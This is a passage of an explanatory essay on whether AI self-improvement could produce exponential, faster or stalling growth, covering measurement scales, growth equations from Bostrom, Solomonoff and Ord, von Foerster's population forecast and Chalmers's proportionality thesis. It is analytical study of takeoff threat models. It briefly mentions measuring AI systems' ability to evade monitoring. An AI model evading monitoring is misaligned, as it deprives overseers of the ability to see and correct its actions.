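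Intuitions about large multiples are unreliable when the choice of scale is not settled. On the chess figures, 33 million times the computing power adds about 1,820 Elo points, roughly the gap between a casual player and a world champion. It also multiplies the odds of winning by 35,000. These numbers describe the same improvement, yet someone who finds 1,820 points reasonable may never call the champion 35,000 times better at chess.

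One could rate each new system by how much computing power an older method would need to match it. A chess program that gained 242 points from a better algorithm would then count as ten times better, because the old algorithm would need ten times the computing power to match it. This is a ratio scale, and it is close to what researchers mean by algorithmic efficiency. But it can't be used to test whether intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, because it makes the two grow together by definition.

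Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and the odds of winning qualify. His more serious demand is that the measure also have the properties that the argument for an intelligence explosion requires. For example, more of it would have to bring proportionately more ability to design AI systems. Odds against a fixed opponent seem not to meet this demand, because a program that already beats a beginner 999 times in 1,000 can multiply its odds by about ten by winning nine more of every 10,000 games. So Ord's point undermines the claim that progress has been linear in any absolute sense, but Thorstad's opponents still need to name a scale on which exponential growth would matter.

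### Small errors and long tasks

On long tasks, it is easier to see why one scale might matter more than another. Suppose that a task has many steps, that an AI system gets each step right with probability s, and that a single mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of completing n steps is s multiplied by itself n times, or s^n. The system therefore completes half its tasks when their length is

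n = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(s)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For small error rates, this is about 0.69 divided by the error rate.

| Success rate per step | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | about 693 steps |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 steps |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress seem to slow when it hasn't. A developer who raises the success rate from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75% gains half a percentage point, then a quarter, but the length of the tasks doubles each time. The popular claim about intelligence assumes that the gain per round does not shrink. Here the gain shrinks if measured by success rate, but is a steady doubling if measured by task length.

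The formula makes strong assumptions, and Sinha and colleagues tested how well real models fit them. They gave language models a list of common words, each paired with a number. Each turn, a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model in this experiment was giving the correct total less than half the time by turn 15. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, its accuracy would have taken 69 turns to fall below half.

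One reason was that mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, models did worse on later turns, and larger models were no more resistant. Models trained to reason before answering were unaffected. But a system that corrects its own errors can last longer than the formula predicts, so the formula can be wrong in either direction.

In another test, the researchers gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If every step was equally reliable, those results correspond to success rates of about 99.99% and 99.95% per step. The two models would have scored almost the same on a test of single steps, even though GPT-5 could do tasks five times as long. Adding up numbers is a small part of intelligence, and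 Sinha and colleagues call improvement on their task necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world.

Scaling laws seem to suggest the opposite. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, for how a language model's loss falls as its developers use more compute, data or adjustable numbers. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included the physicist Jared Kaplan found that loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05. At that rate, ten times the compute reduces the loss by 11%, and halving it takes about a million times the compute. Thorstad cites such laws as further evidence that returns are less than proportional.

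Task length is inversely proportional to the error rate per step, so if the error rate fell as slowly as the loss, task length would grow just as slowly, and doubling it would take a million times the compute, as halving the loss does. For task length to grow exponentially over time, the error rate has to keep halving at regular intervals. That could happen even while the loss falls slowly, because much of the loss comes from words that nobody could predict, such as which of two synonyms a writer chose, and guessing these has little to do with getting a step right. Showing that it does happen requires evidence about the error rates themselves, which a scaling law for loss does not provide.

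### What survives a change of scale

Some claims about growth hold on many scales, and the most basic of these are about order. If one system can do everything another can and more, changing the numbers on the scale does not change which system is more capable. Claims about particular achievements, such as proving a given theorem by a given year, do not require a scale.

Ord also defines a group of "similar" measures, where if one grows without bound, the others do too. Elo ratings and odds are similar in this sense because a rating depends on the logarithm of the odds, which also grows without bound if the odds do, though more slowly.

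The same is true of a finite-time singularity, a curve that passes every finite level before some fixed date. If odds went to infinity by that date, ratings would too. Choosing between an ability score and its logarithm can therefore change whether growth is linear or exponential, but not whether it has a limit or whether it would reach infinity by a certain date. Of the three meanings of "without limit", the strict one is the least sensitive to that choice.

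The problem arises when one measure is bounded and the other is not. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to rate machines. Suppose a system makes mistakes in 5% of its steps, and its makers reduce this by one percentage point a year. The average number of steps per mistake rises from 20 to 25, 33, 50 and 100, and becomes infinite in the fifth year. This is a finite-time singularity, but the system's reliability has only risen in a straight line from 95% to 100% on one kind of task.

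Ord compares this with the history of black holes. In the first mathematical description of a black hole, from 1916, a quantity became infinite at the event horizon, the boundary past which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from their choice of coordinates, unlike the one at the centre. Ord suggests asking whether the infinity in any AI curve also comes from the choice of measure. METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, could go to infinity while the systems still lacked some human abilities.

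Hutter uses the same formula to rescale a bounded score I to 1/(1−I). If I is the share of steps that a system gets right, 1/(1−I) is the average number of steps per mistake. Hutter prefers the original scale, on which a program that scores 0.001 more is only slightly more intelligent.

Whether he is right about the tiny bit depends on how many steps the task has. For a one-step task, scores of 0.99 and 0.999 are nearly the same. For a 1,000-step task in which any mistake means failure, a system that scores 0.99 on each step succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that scores 0.999 succeeds more than a third of the time. But neither choice of scale allows a score better than perfect.

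### Perplexity as a yardstick for AI

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a single measure that AI companies could use to track their progress and agree on limits to it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from one simple process, learning to predict a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how well a model has learned to predict it.

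A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Suppose it gave the four tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 1/4, and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss used in scaling laws.

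OpenAI measures log-perplexity on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

Unlike IQ, log-perplexity has a true zero, which is perfect prediction. A better predictor can compress a text into a smaller file, and halving the log-perplexity halves the size of the file. Log-perplexity is therefore a ratio scale for compression, but not necessarily for intelligence. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares it with reaction time, which has good units and is related to human intelligence, but not linearly. A drop in log-perplexity of only about a sixth, from 0.91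 to 0.76, separates GPT-4 from a model that solved problems no human had solved.

Sudden changes of pace depend less on the choice of scale. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A smooth change of scale would not remove such a sharp bend, because it would multiply the slopes just before and just after the bend by the same factor. The bend could still partly reflect what was measured. For example, if a company trained its models on more code, they would improve faster on a test made of code.

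Kaplan, now chief science officer at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The paper calls loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss leaves out what the model gains in a later stage, reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for good answers and so teach it to solve scientific problems and write code.

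*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reports figures from Kaplan's post for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), which should make it the better model, but it scores 137 to o3's 149. If the index ranks these models correctly, loss can't be used even to rank the ability of models with different training.

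Lower perplexity can also go with more wrong answers for purely mathematical reasons, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves. Suppose two models answer four yes-or-no questions. One gives the right answer a probability of 60% every time, so it gets all four right, and its perplexity is 1.67. The other gives the right answer 95% three times and 40% once, so it gets one wrong, but its perplexity is only 1.31 because it was so confident about the other three.

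Kaplan's other objections are to using the measure as a limit. Companies could shift the number by changing how they train the model or format the test. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), he also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. And since each company tests its models on its own code, nobody can compare their levels. Kaplan thinks the slopes can still be compared, but that comparison is safe only if the companies' tests are equally sensitive to improvement, and models may have less room to improve on code that is easier to predict.

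In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), by contrast, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed perplexity as a good candidate for one of several measures. Kaplan also wants several measures, and oaoage lists overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Unlike IQ, Elo and perplexity, the last of these gives a ratio that bears directly on the loop. If AI doubles the speed of research, the same work takes half the time, though researchers still have to agree on what counts as the same work.

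## Which kinds of feedback produce exponential, faster or stalling growth

Suppose researchers had an agreed measure of AI ability, A. If AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, how fast A rises depends on A itself. The shape of A's growth curve then depends on how strong that feedback is.

### The growth equation

Many models of the loop use a single equation:

rate of improvement = k × A^p

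The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p measures the strength of the feedback. At p = 0 there is no feedback, and ability rises by the same amount every year. Doubling the ability doubles the rate of improvement at p = 1 and quadruples it at p = 2.

In the following table, every system starts with an ability of 1 and improves at first by 0.1 a year.

| Year | p = 0 | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
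|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 7.4 | none |
| 100 | 11 | 36 | 22,026 | none |

The p = 2 curve has a finite-time singularity in year 10 and no value after that.

Once a system has doubled its ability, the next doubling requires twice as large a gain, but the system improves 2^p times as fast. At p = 1 the two effects cancel, so every doubling takes the same time (6.9 years in the table). At p = 1/2 each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before. At p = 2 each takes half as long as the one before (5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25), so infinitely many doublings take 10 years in total. At any p above 1, doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so their sum is finite.

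Exponential growth is therefore a borderline case. If p is 0.9 in the example above, ability reaches about 1,000 after a century, compared with 22,000 at p = 1. If p is 1.1, ability goes to infinity in year 100. But after ten years, ability is 2.6 at p = 0.9, 2.7 at p = 1 and 2.9 at p = 1.1, and these differences are too small to detect with a rough measure.

For rabbits, p equals 1 because each pair breeds more or less independently of the others, so twice as many rabbits have twice as many young. Nobody has given a comparable reason why p should equal exactly 1 for AI research. There, p depends on how quickly discoveries get harder, which researchers usually express through a different number, the returns to research (r). So neither believers in strong feedback nor sceptics have a particular reason to expect exponential growth.

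### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

The speed explosion, in which programs design the ever faster computers they run on, is a case of p = 2. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so the tenth takes about a day and a half and the twentieth takes two minutes. The designers would still experience those two minutes as two years of thinking time. But somebody would also have to manufacture and install the new chips, and that work doesn't speed up just because the designers do.

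The original model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), started from prices. Solomonoff assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years, and that this rate is proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. Once there are as many artificial scientists as human ones, the doubling time falls to two years. A fixed yearly budget buys more artificial scientists each year, and they make the next ones cheaper.

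Solomonoff calculated how long it would take for the number of scientists to become infinite. It would take less than five years if each year's budget could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human computer science community. It would take about 11 years with a tenth of that budget and about 21 with a hundredth. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the time to the singularity less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

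He did not take the infinity literally, writing that infinities like this in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down. He identified the steady fall in the cost of computing as the weak point, since it had depended on replacing vacuum tubes with transistors and transistors with integrated circuits. He could see several more replacements coming, but admitted that beyond those "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". His actual prediction was a scientific community at least 100 times as large after 11 years.

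### Bostrom's optimisation power and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom split the feedback into two parts in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort, adjusted for quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one more unit.

If a system does its own design work, and doubling its intelligence doubles its effort, optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, I. With constant recalcitrance, p = 1 and growth is exponential. Bostrom gets faster growth by assuming instead that recalcitrance is proportional to 1/I, so it falls as intelligence rises. The rate of change of intelligence is then proportional to I × I, so p = 2.

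In Bostrom's example, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures follow if human engineers and the system each supply half the effort at the start, the engineers' effort stays constant, and the engineers alone would have needed 18 months to double the system's intelligence. The rate of change is then k × I × (1 + I), where I is the system's intelligence, k is a constant, and the 1 represents the engineers' effort. As I grows, the engineers' share of the total effort shrinks.

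Recalcitrance can fall without doublings of intelligence getting any easier. If adding a unit of intelligence at level I takes 1/I units of effort, going from 100 to 200 takes as much work as going from 1 to 2.

Bostrom's evidence was the history of computing. If capacity doubled every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort, then each doubling took about the same effort. Thorstad objects that capacity is not intelligence, which he thinks has grown far more slowly. He also objects that the effort was not constant, because the research needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that Bostrom's own equation would therefore not produce even exponential growth.

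The eighteenfold rise is weaker evidence against a singularity than Thorstad suggests, because it measures effort per doubling, whereas recalcitrance is effort per unit. With a doubling every two years, capacity grew about three-millionfold over the same period, so the effort per unit of capacity fell by a factor of more than 160,000. Bostrom's argument needs a slightly larger fall. But if design effort had grown in proportion to capacity, p would have been about 1.8, which still gives a singularity.

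Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his other point, that millions of times more hardware brings only a modest rise in design ability. If he is right, design effort cannot keep up with even a slow rise in the work each doubling requires, and the doublings take longer and longer. Bostrom's defenders can answer that extra hardware also runs extra copies of the designer. The dispute is then about how much adding equally able designers would speed up the work.

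Bostrom also described ways progress might suddenly become easier. For example, a system that had learned from a small database could then read the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds several of these scenarios plausible but thinks they show too little. A system can learn a library's contents only once, so the gain might be large without leading to another. Sustained growth needs recalcitrance to stay low over many rounds of improvement.

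### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Growth can be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. In the growth equation, every p above 1 does lead to one, but Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this is only because the equation uses a power of A.

He replaces A^p with any function of A and adds up the time that a system needs to climb from each level to the next. The faster the system improves at a given level, the less time it spends there. A singularity occurs if the total time for all levels, up to infinity, is finite. The total is finite if the rate of improvement is proportional to A², but infinite if the rate is proportional to A.

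A × log(A) lies between these. It grows faster than A, but not fast enough for ability to become infinite in a finite time. It produces a double exponential, a curve whose logarithm grows exponentially. If ability starts at 2 and its logarithm doubles every year, ability is squared each year, reaching 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then 4.3 billion. In the fifth year alone, it doubles sixteen times.

In Solomonoff's example, the doubling time halves with every doubling, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In the double exponential, it halves once a year, so each year contains only finitely many doublings.

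Ord suggests this could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of A. He found that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who is closely associated with the word "singularity", had preferred the same formula for the same reason. Kurzweil thought it was hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

Ord admits that the zone between exponential and singular growth is narrow in this kind of model. Squaring the logarithm is enough to restore the singularity, and a slight rise in the difficulty of research could push growth below exponential. The zone becomes much wider once the model includes the time each improvement takes.

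### Improvement in rounds

In the equations so far, any gain in ability immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, a company has to design a model, train it and put it to work before it can help develop its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

Suppose that each round of improvement lasts a year and adds A² to ability, A. Starting at 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If the same rule worked continuously, ability would be infinite after one year. With yearly rounds, ability always stays finite, because a finite number of finite gains has a finite sum, however large the gains are. To reach infinity by a certain date, the system must complete infinitely many rounds before then, so the rounds must keep getting shorter, with no minimum length.

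Ord proves that growth in rounds has a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains add up without bound.

The generation times must shrink towards zero, and they must do so quickly. The roboticist Hans Moravec found this when he extended Solomonoff's model. Suppose again that the first generation of machines takes two years to design the next, and that faster machines need proportionally less time.

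| Speed compared with the first generation | Length of rounds in years | Total for infinitely many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles each round (1, 2, 4, 8) | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, ... | 4 years |
| Square of the round number (1, 4, 9, 16) | 2, 0.5, 0.22, 0.13, ... | 3.3 years |
| The round number (1, 2, 3, 4) | 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5, ... | No finite total |

In the last row, the length of each round shrinks towards zero, but a thousand rounds take 15 years and a million take 29. The total time grows without limit, so only finitely many rounds can finish by any date.

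Whether a singularity occurs depends much more on how quickly the rounds shorten than on how much each one adds to ability, A. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. This growth is faster than any in the tables above, but it produces no singularity. In another, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A, yet a singularity occurs after about 101 years. Ability rises by 10 in about the first ten years and by 100 in about 64. By then the loop has run more than 10^43 times, so the example is useful as mathematics but not as a description of any laboratory.

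Real generation times probably have a minimum. According to Ord, some loops that could improve AI take decades, such as developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing method, while others, such as designing a better pretraining process, take months. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes the system good at research. Ord expects this loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same.

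Companies can overlap their projects, so the rounds are less separate than in the model. But Ord gets the same result, with no singularity, from a continuous equation in which the current rate of improvement depends on the ability that systems had a fixed time ago.

If generation times have a minimum, the theorem rules out infinite intelligence by a fixed date, but it doesn't limit how large the gains can be. If each generation took a month and was ten times more able than the last, ability would increase a trillionfold in a year without a singularity.

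### Growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30%

Ord uses an example to show that a rising growth rate is not enough to produce a singularity. In the example, some measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. On the simple equation, this looks like p above 1, which would lead to a singularity. But if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, ability would be about 310 times its starting level after one year and 81 million times after two, and it would still be finite at the end of every month.

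A curve with a singularity can look less alarming at first than one without, so someone who saw only the opening figures would probably pick the wrong curve as the explosive one. In the p = 2 column of the first table, ability grows at a rate of 10% a year at the start, 11% after one year and 12.5% after two, and it becomes infinite in year 10.

### From human speed to machine speed

Because generation times can fall a long way but probably not to zero, Ord considers the following sequence quite plausible:

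1. Human researchers do the work, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more and more of the research. Each round becomes shorter, so the growth rate rises, and growth is faster than exponential.
3. AI does all the research, and the rounds can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off.

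Suppose each round improves ability by 10%. If a round takes a year, ability doubles in a little over seven years, and a thousandfold increase takes about 72 years. If AI shortens the round to a month, ability doubles in about seven months, and the thousandfold increase takes about six years.

The sequence depends on the percentage gain per round staying constant, which Ord assumes without arguing for it. If each round added a fixed amount, growth in the machine-speed phase would be linear. If the gains shrank quickly enough, progress might slow down even if AI took over all the research. A long exponential phase also requires the ceiling to be far above the level at which the rounds stop getting shorter.

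### Growth that levels off

No value of p makes growth stop. Even at p = −1, where every gain slows the next one, ability grows as the square root of time and eventually passes any given level. Models that use only this equation therefore cannot have a ceiling, which Ord points out is a by-product of the formula.

The simplest equation with a ceiling, K, describes logistic growth:

rate of improvement = k × A × (1 − A/K)

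While A is much smaller than K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. When A reaches half of K, the percentage growth rate has fallen by half. At K the growth rate is zero, so A follows an S-shaped curve over time.

Here is an exponential that doubles every year, next to a logistic curve that starts the same way but levels off at 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic |
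|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 891 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 |

After five years the curves differ by 3%, which is less than the error in most measures of AI ability. If the ceiling were a million instead of 1,000, they would look the same for about ten years longer. So early exponential growth is compatible with a ceiling at almost any height. A curve with p = 2 can level off in the same way, after rising even more steeply.

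### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast of a singularity is a 1960 model that predicted the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students published it in the journal *Science*.

They reasoned that crowding slows population growth in most species because the animals compete for food. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might improve its own living conditions and grow faster. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms writes the model with a growth rate proportional to the population to the power 1 + k. Fitting this to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, gave a k of about 1, which corresponds to p = 2 in the growth equation above.

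The formula implied that the doubling time would keep shrinking, from about 30 years in 1960 to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). The table compares the formula's predictions with the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
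| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2015 | 16 | 7.5 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For decades the population was larger than forecast. It fell behind the forecast only from about 1993, halfway to the predicted date, according to Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026). But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, just after the paper appeared. The formula needed the rate to keep rising, to 2.7% a year by 1990, while the actual rate was falling. To anyone checking only the totals, the forecast would have looked right for about thirty years after its central assumption had failed, because the population took that long to lose its lead over the forecast.

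The exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Von Foerster's paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way, which covered errors in fitting the curve but not the possibility that it was the wrong kind of curve. According to Cohen, the prediction failed because the model did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

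Von Foerster seems to have expected something like this. *Time* reported in 1960 that he did not really believe in an infinite population. The complexity researcher Luis Rocha, who knew him and discussed the paper with him, thinks he was making a point about extrapolation. Rocha (2026) writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that past data are a poor guide to the future in systems that adapt and regulate themselves. Von Foerster wanted people to limit population growth deliberately before a shortage of resources limited it.

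Other curves also fit the population figures. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable match with a slightly larger exponent and a singularity around 2100. A follow-up, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, also gets a reasonable match by adding a logistic term to account for limited resources. These fits show that the same data can be compatible with an infinite population in 2026, an infinite population in 2100 and growth that slows down. They were made by eye and with hindsight, so they are not rival forecasts.

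To learn the shape of a growth curve, the number of doublings the data cover matters more than the number of years. By von Foerster's formula, the population grew only about thirtyfold over the nearly two thousand years of data, which is roughly five doublings. Records of AI progress can cover many more doublings in a few years, depending on the measure, but the claim they are supposed to support also extends much further.

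Ord explains that no finite record can settle whether a curve has a singularity, because that depends on the feedback at every level of ability, including levels that no system has reached. Feedback that is weak now could become strong later, or the reverse. Ord therefore considers a measured p above 1 only limited evidence for an explosion, and a p below 1 only limited evidence against one. When p is close to 1, small errors in measuring it also make a huge difference to the forecast.

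Ord also suggests looking at whether p is rising or falling, and at how quickly and how far generation times can shrink. Companies can measure generation times without agreeing on a definition of intelligence. He thinks it may be good policy to make the leading AI companies report these times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

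## Whether a more intelligent designer builds a proportionately more intelligent successor

How strongly intelligence feeds back on itself depends on how much better a designer gets at designing as it becomes more intelligent. According to Chalmers's proportionality thesis, design ability rises at least in proportion to intelligence. Nobody can test this on machines far more intelligent than humans, so both sides rely on evidence from inventors, fossils and gifted children, and on mathematics.

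### What the thesis requires

Suppose one designer is 10% more intelligent than another. If the thesis is true, the best machine the first can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best machine the second can design.

Even if more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent successors, the loop starts only if people can build something more intelligent than they are. If every designer could build only machines 10% less intelligent than itself, better designers would still build proportionately better machines, but each generation would be less intelligent than the one before.

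In Chalmers's example, each gain in intelligence is half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on). A designer that is 1% more intelligent therefore builds a successor that is only about 0.5% more intelligent, and the series levels off about 21% above the start. The table shows where the series ends, as a multiple of the starting level, when the 0.5% figure is replaced with other values.

| Improvement in the successor for each extra 1% in the designer | First machine 10% better than its makers | First machine twice as good as its makers |
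|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.21 | 4 |
| 0.9% | 2.6 | 1,024 |
| 0.98% | 117 | about a quadrillion |
| 1% | no limit | no limit |

(The formula is g^(1/(1 − c)), where g is the first step, 1.1 or 2, and c is the number in the left-hand column.)

In this model, growth has no limit only if proportionality holds in full, but machines can still far surpass humans if it falls slightly short. With a value of 0.98 and a first gain of 10%, they pass a hundred times human intelligence after 168 rounds, compared with 49 under full proportionality. With a value of 0.9, they never reach three times human intelligence unless the first gain is larger. These figures assume that the value is the same at every level of intelligence, which there is no particular reason to expect.

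Chalmers grants that one might reasonably doubt that the thesis holds for all possible systems and "all the way to infinity", but he needs it to hold only for one kind of system and a limited number of rounds. He also grants that if the thesis is true on one scale of intelligence, it will fail on another, such as a logarithmic one.

Chalmers considers whether people are already near the upper limit of intelligence, or cannot build anything more intelligent than themselves, but he thinks the most serious obstacle of this kind is perhaps that the gains may shrink with each successor. Designers might also reach a dead end, where every small change makes the machine worse. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely because a mind can vary in so many ways, and because designers, unlike evolution, can jump to a very different design that looks promising.

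In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers called it a "mild disappointment" that none had focused on the thesis. One of the most interesting challenges came from a teacher in the audience at a Berkeley discussion, who applied Good's argument to teaching. Suppose we train a superteacher, better than any existing teacher at everything teachers do. Training teachers is one of those things, so the superteacher can train an even better teacher, and a "teaching explosion" follows.

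Hardly anyone would expect teaching ability to explode, with each generation of teachers training a better one. Chalmers points out that we may not know how to train the first superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, partly because the pupils' brains have limits. Anyone who believes in an intelligence explosion has to explain why designing AI is different. One plausible answer is that AI developers can change the machine itself and copy the result, whereas teachers can't alter a child's brain and have to start again with every child.

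### Alan Turing and the average person

In his short argument for the thesis, Chalmers expects a 10% rise in abilities related to intelligence to bring breakthroughs, which would make the next gain much larger than 10%. As evidence, he compares an average person with Alan Turing, the mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936. Chalmers considers the gap in their design ability relatively small, but says it made "the difference between a computer and nothing of importance".

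Thorstad objects that this is only one point on the curve the thesis describes. It is also a favourable point, because easy discoveries are still available when a field is new. Sceptics can accept that greater design ability brought more than proportional returns in the 1930s and still expect those returns to fall later.

Thorstad also objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. In his view, plenty of people alive at the time may have surpassed Turing in intelligence, yet few of them could have designed a computer as well as he did. Chalmers could talk only about design ability, but Thorstad thinks the example would still fail. It is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. And Turing's success might show that he was a far better designer than the average person, in which case a large difference in design ability produced the large difference in results.

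Thorstad is right that the example cannot show proportionality, because no scale of intelligence shows that Turing's lead over the average person was small. The example also exaggerates how much depended on Turing. The American logician Alonzo Church published an equivalent account of computation in the same year, so the computer might have arrived only a little later if Turing had been slightly less able. But the example shows that people with the same kind of brain can differ enormously in what they design.

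### Four times the brain of a chimpanzee

Evolution offers a much longer record than one inventor's career. AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) to argue that the returns to intelligence did not fall steeply along the evolutionary path to humans.

The human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. The body could use that energy for its immune system instead, so natural selection favours a bigger brain only if the extra thinking is more useful. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy. If more thinking brought little further benefit, selection would favour using the saved energy elsewhere, and brains would shrink. In human ancestors, brains became better organised and also grew. Yudkowsky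 concludes that better organisation made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. For example, when lamps become more efficient, people may spend more on lighting in total because the same amount of light costs less.

He also notes that about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early upright-walking relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If each gain in intelligence had been far harder than the one before, the second stage should have taken far longer than the first. But nobody has measured how much intelligence each stage added, and selection for intelligence may have become stronger, which would hide a rise in difficulty.

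Yudkowsky's answer comes from population genetics. A mutation that gives its carriers a reproductive advantage of s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole species, and this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of size N. With an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations. If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, the chance would be 0.06% and the time 87,500 generations, so evolution would nearly stop. Yudkowsky argues that because human brains kept evolving, the benefit of each improvement cannot have dwindled.

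But the formula measures benefit in offspring, not in thinking ability. Yudkowsky concedes that the two benefits can differ in size. If everyone wants the cleverest available partner, a tiny mental advantage can bring a large reproductive one.

Brains might also have grown because people began to live longer. Econlib (2005) quotes the economist Arthur Robson, who argues that hunter-gatherers could never have made up for the resources spent raising their children if they had died as young as chimpanzees do. When mortality falls, a large, slow-growing brain has more years to make up for the resources needed to grow it. This weakens Yudkowsky's inference, because larger brains could then have evolved even if they worked no better than before.

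The growth in brain size did not continue, either. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do today, and Yudkowsky accepts that selection has not strongly favoured larger brains in recent evolutionary history. This may be partly because large heads make childbirth difficult, but extra intelligence may also have stopped leading to more children. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian thinks it very likely that adding brain cells indefinitely brings diminishing returns.

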